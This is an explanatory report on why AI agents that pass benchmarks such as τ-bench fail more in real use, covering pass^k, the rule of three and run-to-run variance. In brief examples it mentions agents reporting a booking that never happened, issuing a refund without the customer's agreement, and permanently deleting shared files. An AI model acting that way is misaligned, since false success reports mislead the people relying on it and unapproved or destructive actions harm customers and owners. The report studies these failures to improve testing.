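# Reliability of AI agents at scale and on edge cases: why success in tests does not predict performance in use

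## What is an AI agent, and what would make one reliable?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. A language model on its own takes in and produces text, but an agent can also take actions such as editing a file, booking a flight or paying out money. Agents are increasingly common across industries, with uses including customer service, software engineering and research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

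Agents often do well in a test or a small trial, then fail more often or more seriously when an organisation uses them more widely. Knowing what an agent consists of and how developers test it helps explain why.

### A refund, step by step

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one, while in an agent the model's output determines the next step. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness.

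*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop. In one case, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a steel water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, but not both. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts.

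When the customer's first message arrives, the scaffold assembles a long text for the model: the shop's policy, a description of each tool, and the conversation so far. The model then outputs either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool. The policy requires an identity check before anything else, so the model should first ask for her email address, or for her name and postcode. Once she gives her name and postcode, the model requests the tool that finds a customer by those details. The scaffold runs the tool on the shop's database and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

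In the next round, the agent fetches the order, which lists the bottle, its price and the status "delivered". In further rounds, it looks up cheaper beds and chairs. The return is worth $54.04 to her and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should explain that she can have only one of them, give both figures, state the details of the return and wait for a "yes". Only then should it call the return tool, with an order number, an item number and a payment method. The tool changes the order's status to "return requested".

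The model produces only text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as reading or changing the database. Which mistakes the tools block therefore depends on how programmers wrote them. The shop's tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but they will process a return even if she hasn't agreed to it.

### How developers test agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each result. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks like Mei Davis's. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see, and the agent may take at most 30 actions. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. At the end of the run, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed (54.04 and 41.64 in Mei Davis's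 task). The run passes or fails, with no partial credit. The success rate is the share of runs that pass, averaged over the tasks.

Grading the database rather than the conversation matters because an agent can report a success that never happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its closing message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also notes that a test of an agent always measures a model and a scaffold together. The same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

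Graders can wrongly pass or fail a run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run still passes if the agent issues the right refund without waiting for the customer's agreement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent could do everything right on such a task and still fail. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included corrections to the older tasks in its 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*.

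An agent's success rate depends on the tasks it is tested on, and a harder set can cut that rate by more than half. In 2024 the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed about 61% of retail runs. By 2026 leading models routinely scored above 80% on the retail, airline and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. But on the banking tasks Sierra had added by then, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, the best model scored 25.5% in March 2026. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since reached 51.3%.

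### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. A reliable agent does it dependably when the task is repeated or conditions change, and its failures are predictable and do limited harm. According to Anthropic, a developer might first ask of a task, "Can we do this at all?", which calls for hard tests and low scores to begin with. Later the developer might ask, "Can we still do this reliably?" The score should then be close to 100%, and any drop is treated as a sign that something has broken.

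Even a high success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 90% of requests. Agent A fails whenever the customer paid partly by gift card, which happens in a tenth of orders. Agent B fails at random on one request in ten. A shop that knows A's weakness can send gift-card orders to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. With B, the shop can't tell which requests are likely to fail, so its staff have to check every request to catch the bad refunds.

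Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between a model that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. Developers can repair the first kind or put a guardrail around it, but they can't tell from an average score which kind they have.

But A has this advantage only if someone has found the pattern and the task mix (how often each kind of case occurs) stays roughly the same. If gift cards rise to 40% of orders after Christmas and nobody has diverted them, A's success rate falls to 60% while B's stays at 90%.

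### Four aspects of reliability

Engineers defined reliability long before AI agents existed, as the chance that a system will do its job without failing over a stated period and in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer directly to agents. It needs a clear notion of failure, but an agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route. It also needs a known pattern of use, but an agent may meet any web page and any phrasing a customer chooses. The software, data and users around the agent also keep changing. The researchers therefore looked at what aviation, nuclear power, car-making and similar industries expect of their systems, and found four recurring requirements that they could turn into measurements for agents.

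Consistency means behaving the same way each time a task is repeated. A reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. In an example from the same paper, an inconsistent airline agent might approve a refund request on three of five attempts and deny the same request on the other two, under the same policy. The airline could then give different answers to two customers in the same position, which could create a legal problem.

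Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when wording, tools or surroundings change. Aviation regulators require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. An agent faces more ordinary changes, such as a customer writing "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", a database returning dates in a new format, or a search tool timing out. After a timeout, a robust agent tries the search again or reports that one source was unavailable, while a brittle one may conclude that there was nothing to find.

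An agent is predictable if people can tell in advance where it will fail. Nuclear engineers, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. For agents, much depends on the confidence they assign to their own answers. An agent is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be correct. An agent that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. To be useful for that, its confidence also has to be higher on the answers that turn out to be right.

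The last aspect is bounded harm, a limit on the damage when a failure does come. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and accepts minor faults far more often. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. When one fails, it puts a file in the wrong folder. The other, on two occasions, permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. The success rate treats them as equals. (The paper's own word for this aspect is "safety", in a narrow sense that leaves out deliberate attacks and the broader question of whether an AI system's goals match human values.)

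More of each aspect of reliability is not always better. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be highly consistent but not very useful. Variety is probably less useful in an agent that handles refunds.

### How much reliability is enough?

How reliable an agent needs to be depends heavily on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. A programmer who uses a coding assistant reads each suggested change and can reject it, so a bad suggestion wastes some time and is annoying. When a customer-service agent issues refunds by itself, every error reaches a customer or the accounts. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect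 reliability, to human review.

How reliable an agent should be before it acts alone is a matter of judgement. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work, or between one failure in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. In their view, it would then no longer matter much whether the remaining failures were predictable. They give no measurements to support this range, and lower reliability would presumably be acceptable for low-stakes work such as handling a shop's water bottle returns.

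Human review also protects less than it seems to. People tend to trust automated output and discount signs that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an agent gets 100 of every 1,000 refunds wrong and a reviewer catches eight errors in ten, 20 wrong refunds still go through, even though the shop pays someone to check all 1,000.

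A check by the customer can also fail. In another τ-bench case, the simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably with a particular power source. The agent picked the wrong lamp. The customer approved it without checking its features, and the exchange went ahead with the required "yes" on record.

### How use differs from a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Faulty tasks and lenient graders explain some of that gap, but even a well-made benchmark would differ from daily use in four ways.

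In use, the same task keeps coming back. A benchmark score may rest on a single run at each task, while a shop handles much the same return every day and needs the agent to get it right every time. (Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that all of k runs at a task succeed.)

Tasks can also be longer in use than in tests. Thirty actions are enough for a refund, but a programming or research project may need far more. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can compound over many steps.

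Higher volume also exposes rare faults. A fault that affects one request in a thousand will probably not appear in 115 test runs, but it will appear about ten times a day in a business that handles 10,000 requests daily.

Some requests in real use are also unlike anything in the test. Yao and colleagues rewrote their test customers' instructions until each one allowed only one correct outcome, because their grading method requires it. Their test shop has 50 types of product, 500 customers and tidy records. Real customers leave out the order number, change their minds halfway, or ask for something the policy doesn't cover, and nobody has written down the right answer beforehand.

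## How much does a successful test prove?

Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 50 requests and every run passes. The agent might never fail, but one that fails on 2% of requests would also pass all 50 more than a third of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A clean test can rule out high failure rates but not low ones, and how low a rate it can rule out depends on the number of runs and the requests they covered.

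### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's chance of failing on one request. Its chance of passing is then 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as implausibly high if it would have made the clean test less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

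p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. With 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and with 300, as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for high-stakes work, which would take between 3,000 and 300,000 clean runs to show. Either a single failure among the shop's 50 runs or a 99% confidence level instead of 95% would raise its bound from 6% to about 9%.

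The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability for this particular agent requires a prior view of how reliable it was likely to be.

Medical researchers have long used the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to an agent's grader. The τ-bench grader doesn't check whether the customer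 agreed, so 50 passes give no upper limit on how often the agent goes ahead without the customer's agreement.

### Which runs count

The derivation multiplies the chances of separate runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Fifty runs of Mei Davis's return might all pass because the agent handles that return well, and they would reveal nothing about gift-card orders. Even different cases can be linked, for example when one customer sends several requests or one outage affects a whole afternoon. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether a self-driving car should brake. They regard its successive decisions as approximately independent at best, because those decisions concern much the same stretch of road. An assessor who doubts independence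 also has reason to worry more about failures that arrive together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more consecutive failures call for even more testing before confidence recovers.

The bound also applies to wider use only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases in use. Suppose a tenth of the shop's orders involve gift cards. Fifty randomly chosen requests would include about five of them. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation shows that after five clean runs, the failure rate on gift-card orders could still be up to 45%. An agent can therefore stay within the overall bound of 6% and still fail often on a small group of requests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a program's reliability is always relative to the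 setting in which it runs. For example, the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

The amount of detail the shop keeps about its failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad study records that show when a car's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They find that claims based on such records can still be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail. A refund log that records only "failed" has a similar gap, since it doesn't distinguish refusing a valid refund from paying one twice.

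### More runs or more tasks?

A tester limited to 200 runs could try 200 requests once each or 50 requests four times each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a formula that helps the tester choose.

In their framework each task has its own chance of success, written ρ. If the agent makes N runs at a task, the share that pass will differ from ρ by luck, with a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/N. Luck also enters through the tasks. Some are easier for the agent than others, so the score depends on which ones the tester happened to draw. The variance of ρ from task to task is written τ² (the symbol has nothing to do with τ-bench). For M tasks drawn independently, the two kinds of luck add up to the variance of the measured success rate:

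Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

Here E[ ] means the average over all tasks. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one. Adding tasks reduces both the error from which tasks were sampled and the error from chance variation between runs. Running the same tasks more times reduces only the latter, because N divides only the second term.

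Suppose half of the shop's requests are returns, which the agent always gets right (ρ = 1.0), and half are exchanges, which it gets right 60% of the time (ρ = 0.6). Its true success rate is 80%. Both values of ρ differ from that by 0.2, so τ² is 0.04. The product ρ(1 − ρ) is 0 for returns and 0.24 for exchanges, which averages 0.12. With 50 requests and one run each, the variance is (0.04 + 0.12)/50 = 0.0032 and the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. A score between about 69% and 91% would be unsurprising.

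| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 requests, 1 run each | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 50 requests, 4 runs each | 200 | 3.7 points |
| 50 requests, 10 runs each | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 50 requests, unlimited runs | no limit | 2.8 points |
| 200 requests, 1 run each | 200 | 2.8 points |

Trying 200 requests once each gives as precise an estimate of the success rate as repeating 50 requests indefinitely. A random sample of 50 may include 30 exchanges or only 20, and repeating the same requests doesn't change the mix. The shop does need repeats to tell whether a failed exchange would fail every time or only sometimes.

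Someone who counts repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks will be far too confident in the measured success rate. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

The formula assumes that the tester drew the tasks at random from the work the agent will do, but benchmark designers may have chosen theirs differently. The paper points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. If the shop's test contained only returns, the agent would score 100% in every run and the estimated standard error would be zero, but the shop would learn nothing about exchanges. Even for a single task, a perfect record makes the estimated standard error zero without showing that the agent always succeeds. By the calculation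 behind the rule of three, 20 passes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

It takes less data to find out which of two agents does better on a given set of tasks, because the difficulty of the tasks affects both and largely cancels out. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 98 retail tasks. It scored 64.0% before and 67.9% after. Each score had a standard error of about 4 points, but the standard error of the difference, calculated task by task, was only 0.8 points. The improvement on retail tasks was therefore probably real, even though neither score was a precise estimate of how the model would do on retail work in general.

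### The same test, ten times over

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much an agent's results vary by chance from run to run. It uses SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. An agent has to change the code so that automated tests pass. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 runs.

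The gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The model Qwen3-32B in the scaffold R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed between runs.

Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not make the scores steadier in any case, and some varied more. With this randomness off, a setting called temperature 0, a model should in theory always produce the same text. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

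Small differences grow because the model reads its own earlier text at every step. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Then, in one run, the model planned to search for a particular piece of code, while in the other it planned to check the source code more generally. In the first run, it looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the problem.

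These models solved between about 16% and 65% of the problems. Stronger agents should show less noise because they have fewer failures that can vary from run to run. If an agent averages 95% on 500 tasks and its runs are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed about one point. But the measured noise covers only chance variation between runs on the same problems, not the choice of problems. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the 500 problems were a random sample of such work, the standard error of a single full run would be 2.1 points by Milletarì and Kundu's formula.

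Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs about nine full runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Two runs are enough for a 5-point improvement. Some researchers now measure the noise first. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each of eight unmodified set-ups three times and used the spread in the results to judge its changes, most of which it tested only once. This saves money but assumes the changes don't make the agent more erratic.

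### Choosing the best result

Luck distorts results more when people choose which one to report. A developer who ran Qwen3-32B ten times in R2E-Gym and published only the best score would report 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above the average. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be only noise of this kind.

A team can report an inflated score without being dishonest. Suppose it tries ten versions of its scaffold, none of which makes any real difference, runs each one once and keeps the top scorer. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner's score will on average be about 2.3 points too high. The team can remove this bias by running the winner again and reporting only the new score.

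A demonstration is usually a single run, and the presenter may have picked it from several. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A presenter who made five attempts at each problem could therefore show a success on more than half of them, including many that the agent would probably fail for a new user.

A team can also repeat a whole test until the agent passes every request. The agent that fails on 2% of requests has a 36% chance of passing 50 in a row. If the team makes up to three attempts, the chance of at least one perfect run rises to 74%. The rule of three is valid for a test that the team planned in advance and ran once, but its bound is too low if the team reports only the best of three runs.

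If developers fix an agent's failures and rerun the same 50 requests, a clean result shows mainly that those 50 now work. The repair may also have broken something else. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident in a repaired program is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. In practice, this means restarting the count of clean runs, preferably on new requests.

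### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced the same arithmetic in aircraft and reactor control software well before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers would expect to wait over a million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

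Fixing bugs as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and those that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected this trend for an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first bugs. According to the projection, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

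According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. By the same formula, if a shop knew only that its agent had completed 300 runs without failing, the chance that the agent would handle the next 10,000 requests without a failure would be about 3%.

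The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far these cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers in the United States. In 2013, human drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
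|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate lower than for human drivers, if the cars are 20% better (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

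The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The same fleet could answer the first question for injuries in two months. Testing therefore works well enough for common failures, but not for the rare and serious ones that people worry about most.

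How far this applies to AI agents depends on the work. A test car has to drive every mile in real time, but a shop can run thousands of simulated refunds at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for such exceptions, noting that a system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their one-in-a-billion standard. They added that checking whether each answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. Three university researchers completed 60,000 runs for the SWE-Bench Verified study, twice the number needed for a bound of one in 10,000. But those runs covered only 500 different problems, so they could not have supported such a bound for coding work in general, even if every one had passed.

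In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubts were now whether the simulation and the program that grades the results could be trusted. They also say that how much reliability anyone can prove depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, of a fixed numerical limit for all systems.

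### Evidence from outside the test

The observer in Littlewood and Strigini's formula starts with no prior knowledge, but engineers usually have some. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car company is 90% confident, before any road test, that it has met its goal of making a car 100 times safer than human drivers. With that prior confidence, it would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

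The company starts with odds of nine to one that the car is 100 times safer. For the remaining 10%, the calculation uses the worst case, a car that only just misses the target, because that kind of failure is the hardest to detect. Such a car would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, compared with over 99% for the safer car. The clean record is therefore about twice as likely if the company is right, which raises the odds to nineteen to one, or 95%.

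By the same reasoning, the shop would need about 7,500 clean runs of its agent, instead of 30,000, to support a bound of one failure in 10,000. But it would first need to be 90% confident that the true failure rate is no more than one in a million.

No one could reasonably be that confident about a language model on its own. Zhao and colleagues expect the confidence to come from simpler parts around the machine-learning system, such as a separate mechanism that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these parts by conventional methods. Similarly, a refund tool can include ordinary code that rejects any refund larger than the price of the order. Programmers can check that code directly, so the shop needs far fewer test runs to rule out such overpayments. The safeguard wouldn't make the agent better at deciding who is entitled to a refund.

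Prior evidence can also raise the amount of testing needed. With only 10% confidence at the start, the car company would need 476 million miles, more than in the original RAND calculation. A high starting figure also needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry collects little evidence of this kind, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

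A track record also loses some of its value when the system changes, such as when a developer replaces an agent's underlying model. If the car company has driven its 69 million clean miles and then updates the software, it needs another 19 million even if it is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. If it is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, well over twice what the first version needed.

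## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An agent's results can change even when its software stays the same. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use each. Every model tried every task three times. In 22.5% of the 2,286 pairs of model and task, the model passed some runs and failed others. It passed all three runs in 12.5% of pairs and failed all three in 65.0%.

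By Lee's counts, a model that succeeded at a task in one run succeeded again in another run 68% of the time. The average success rate was only 24%, so one success is good evidence that a model can do a task, but the next attempt still has nearly a one-in-three chance of failing. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the data, succeeded again 79% of the time.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. For a single task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent's chance of success on the task is ρ and the runs are independent, then

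pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

pass^k = ρ^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these figures over its tasks. When k is 1, both equal the success rate.

Suppose Agent C has an 80% chance of success at every task, while Agent D always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails the other 20%.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
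| Chance of a second success after a first | 80% | 100% |

Over 1,000 varied requests, each agent would fail about 200 times, but only D's failures are predictable. A shop that tries D once on each kind of request learns which kinds to leave to its staff. If eight customers want the same return, C has only a 17% chance of serving all of them correctly. But a second attempt will usually succeed after C fails, and never after D does.

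Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs at a task, the unbiased estimates (those that are right on average over many such tests) are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The formula for pass^k gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes three of five runs at an exchange, the five runs form ten pairs. Both runs passed in three pairs and at least one passed in nine, so the estimates are 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2.

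Squaring the observed success rate instead gives too high a figure on average. If the agent's true chance of succeeding at the exchange is 60%, its true pass^2 is 36%. Over many five-run tests, the formula averages 36% and squaring averages about 41%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that squaring is like drawing runs with replacement, so it sometimes pairs a successful run with itself and counts one pass as two.

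Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose a test has equal numbers of returns and exchanges, and an agent always gets returns right but gets exchanges right 60% of the time. Its pass^8 is 100% for returns and 1.7% for exchanges, which averages 51%. Raising its overall success rate of 80% to the eighth power would instead give 17%. With an overall success rate of p, pass^k can therefore be anywhere from p^k to p.

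### What repeated tests have found

pass@k became popular in code generation, where automated tests can pick out a program that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 for work such as customer service, where every run counts. GPT-4o's 61% success rate on the retail tasks came with a pass^8 below 25%. With a 61% chance at every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so there must have been a good number of tasks that it handled almost every time.

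Success rates have risen a lot since then. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* leaderboard lists GLM-5 at 89.7% in 2026. The leaderboard has no pass^k figures, so by the limits above, GLM-5's pass^8 could be anywhere from 42% to 90%.

Recent models can have similar success rates but very different consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found this in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using a benchmark called Thinkingbox. It has 507 tasks set in five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. A run passes only if the final records are exactly right, with nothing missing or extra, and 30 tasks also set a requirement for the agent's closing message. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, resetting the records before each run.

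| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real versions of Agents D and C. Their success rates differ by less than a percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra passed every run on more than three times as many tasks. It also failed every run on 147 tasks, nearly five times as many as Kimi-K3. A firm that wants to hand over whole categories of work would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, provided the firm first finds out which categories not to hand over.

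These counts are more reliable than the pass^20 figures in the same paper, which come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Li and colleagues chose that method because it separates models on hard tasks, where few or no models pass all 20 runs. The method gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, but the model passed all 20 runs on only 13.4% of the tasks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing show a similar gap. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, and in all ten on about 36%.

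With fewer runs, testers miss some of the inconsistency. An agent with an 80% chance at a task will pass three runs in a row about half the time. So some of the pairs that Lee counted as always succeeding would probably have failed at least once in 20 attempts, the number used in Thinkingbox.

### Why identical runs differ

Part of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, and part from small rounding differences that remain at temperature 0. The rounding differs because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the server adds numbers.

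Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of randomness from three smaller models. They set the temperature to 0 and used software that does the same arithmetic however it groups the requests. Consistency improved for two models and got worse for the third.

| Model | pass^3, normal settings | pass^3, randomness removed | Success rate, randomness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
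| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 29.3% |

If each task had then gone the same way in all three runs, pass^3 would have equalled the success rate. For all three models, pass^3 was well below the success rate, so something outside the model must still have differed between runs. The researchers don't identify the cause, but a window opening a moment later would be enough to change the screenshot.

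Agents can also become less reliable when their surroundings change in ways unrelated to the task. In another experiment, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's fell from 45% to 42%, which could have been chance, and the score for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 barely changed.

When an agent talks to customers, their wording can change from one run to the next. In the original τ-bench experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer worded the same request differently each time. The simulated users in Thinkingbox also vary their wording. The pass^k scores on both benchmarks therefore partly measure how well an agent handles different phrasing, which is closer to what a shop needs than exact repetition.

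Unclear instructions had a larger effect than cosmetic changes. An agent may interpret a vague request in different reasonable ways from one run to the next, but the grader accepts only one of them. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi K2.5. However, the rewritten instructions drew on the grading program, and few customers could describe what they want so exactly.

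*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also found that ambiguity makes agents less consistent. The study ran six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each on 19 short tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same input. Some requests were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The inputs that a model gave its tools were less similar from run to run when requests were vague (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they were clear (0.72).

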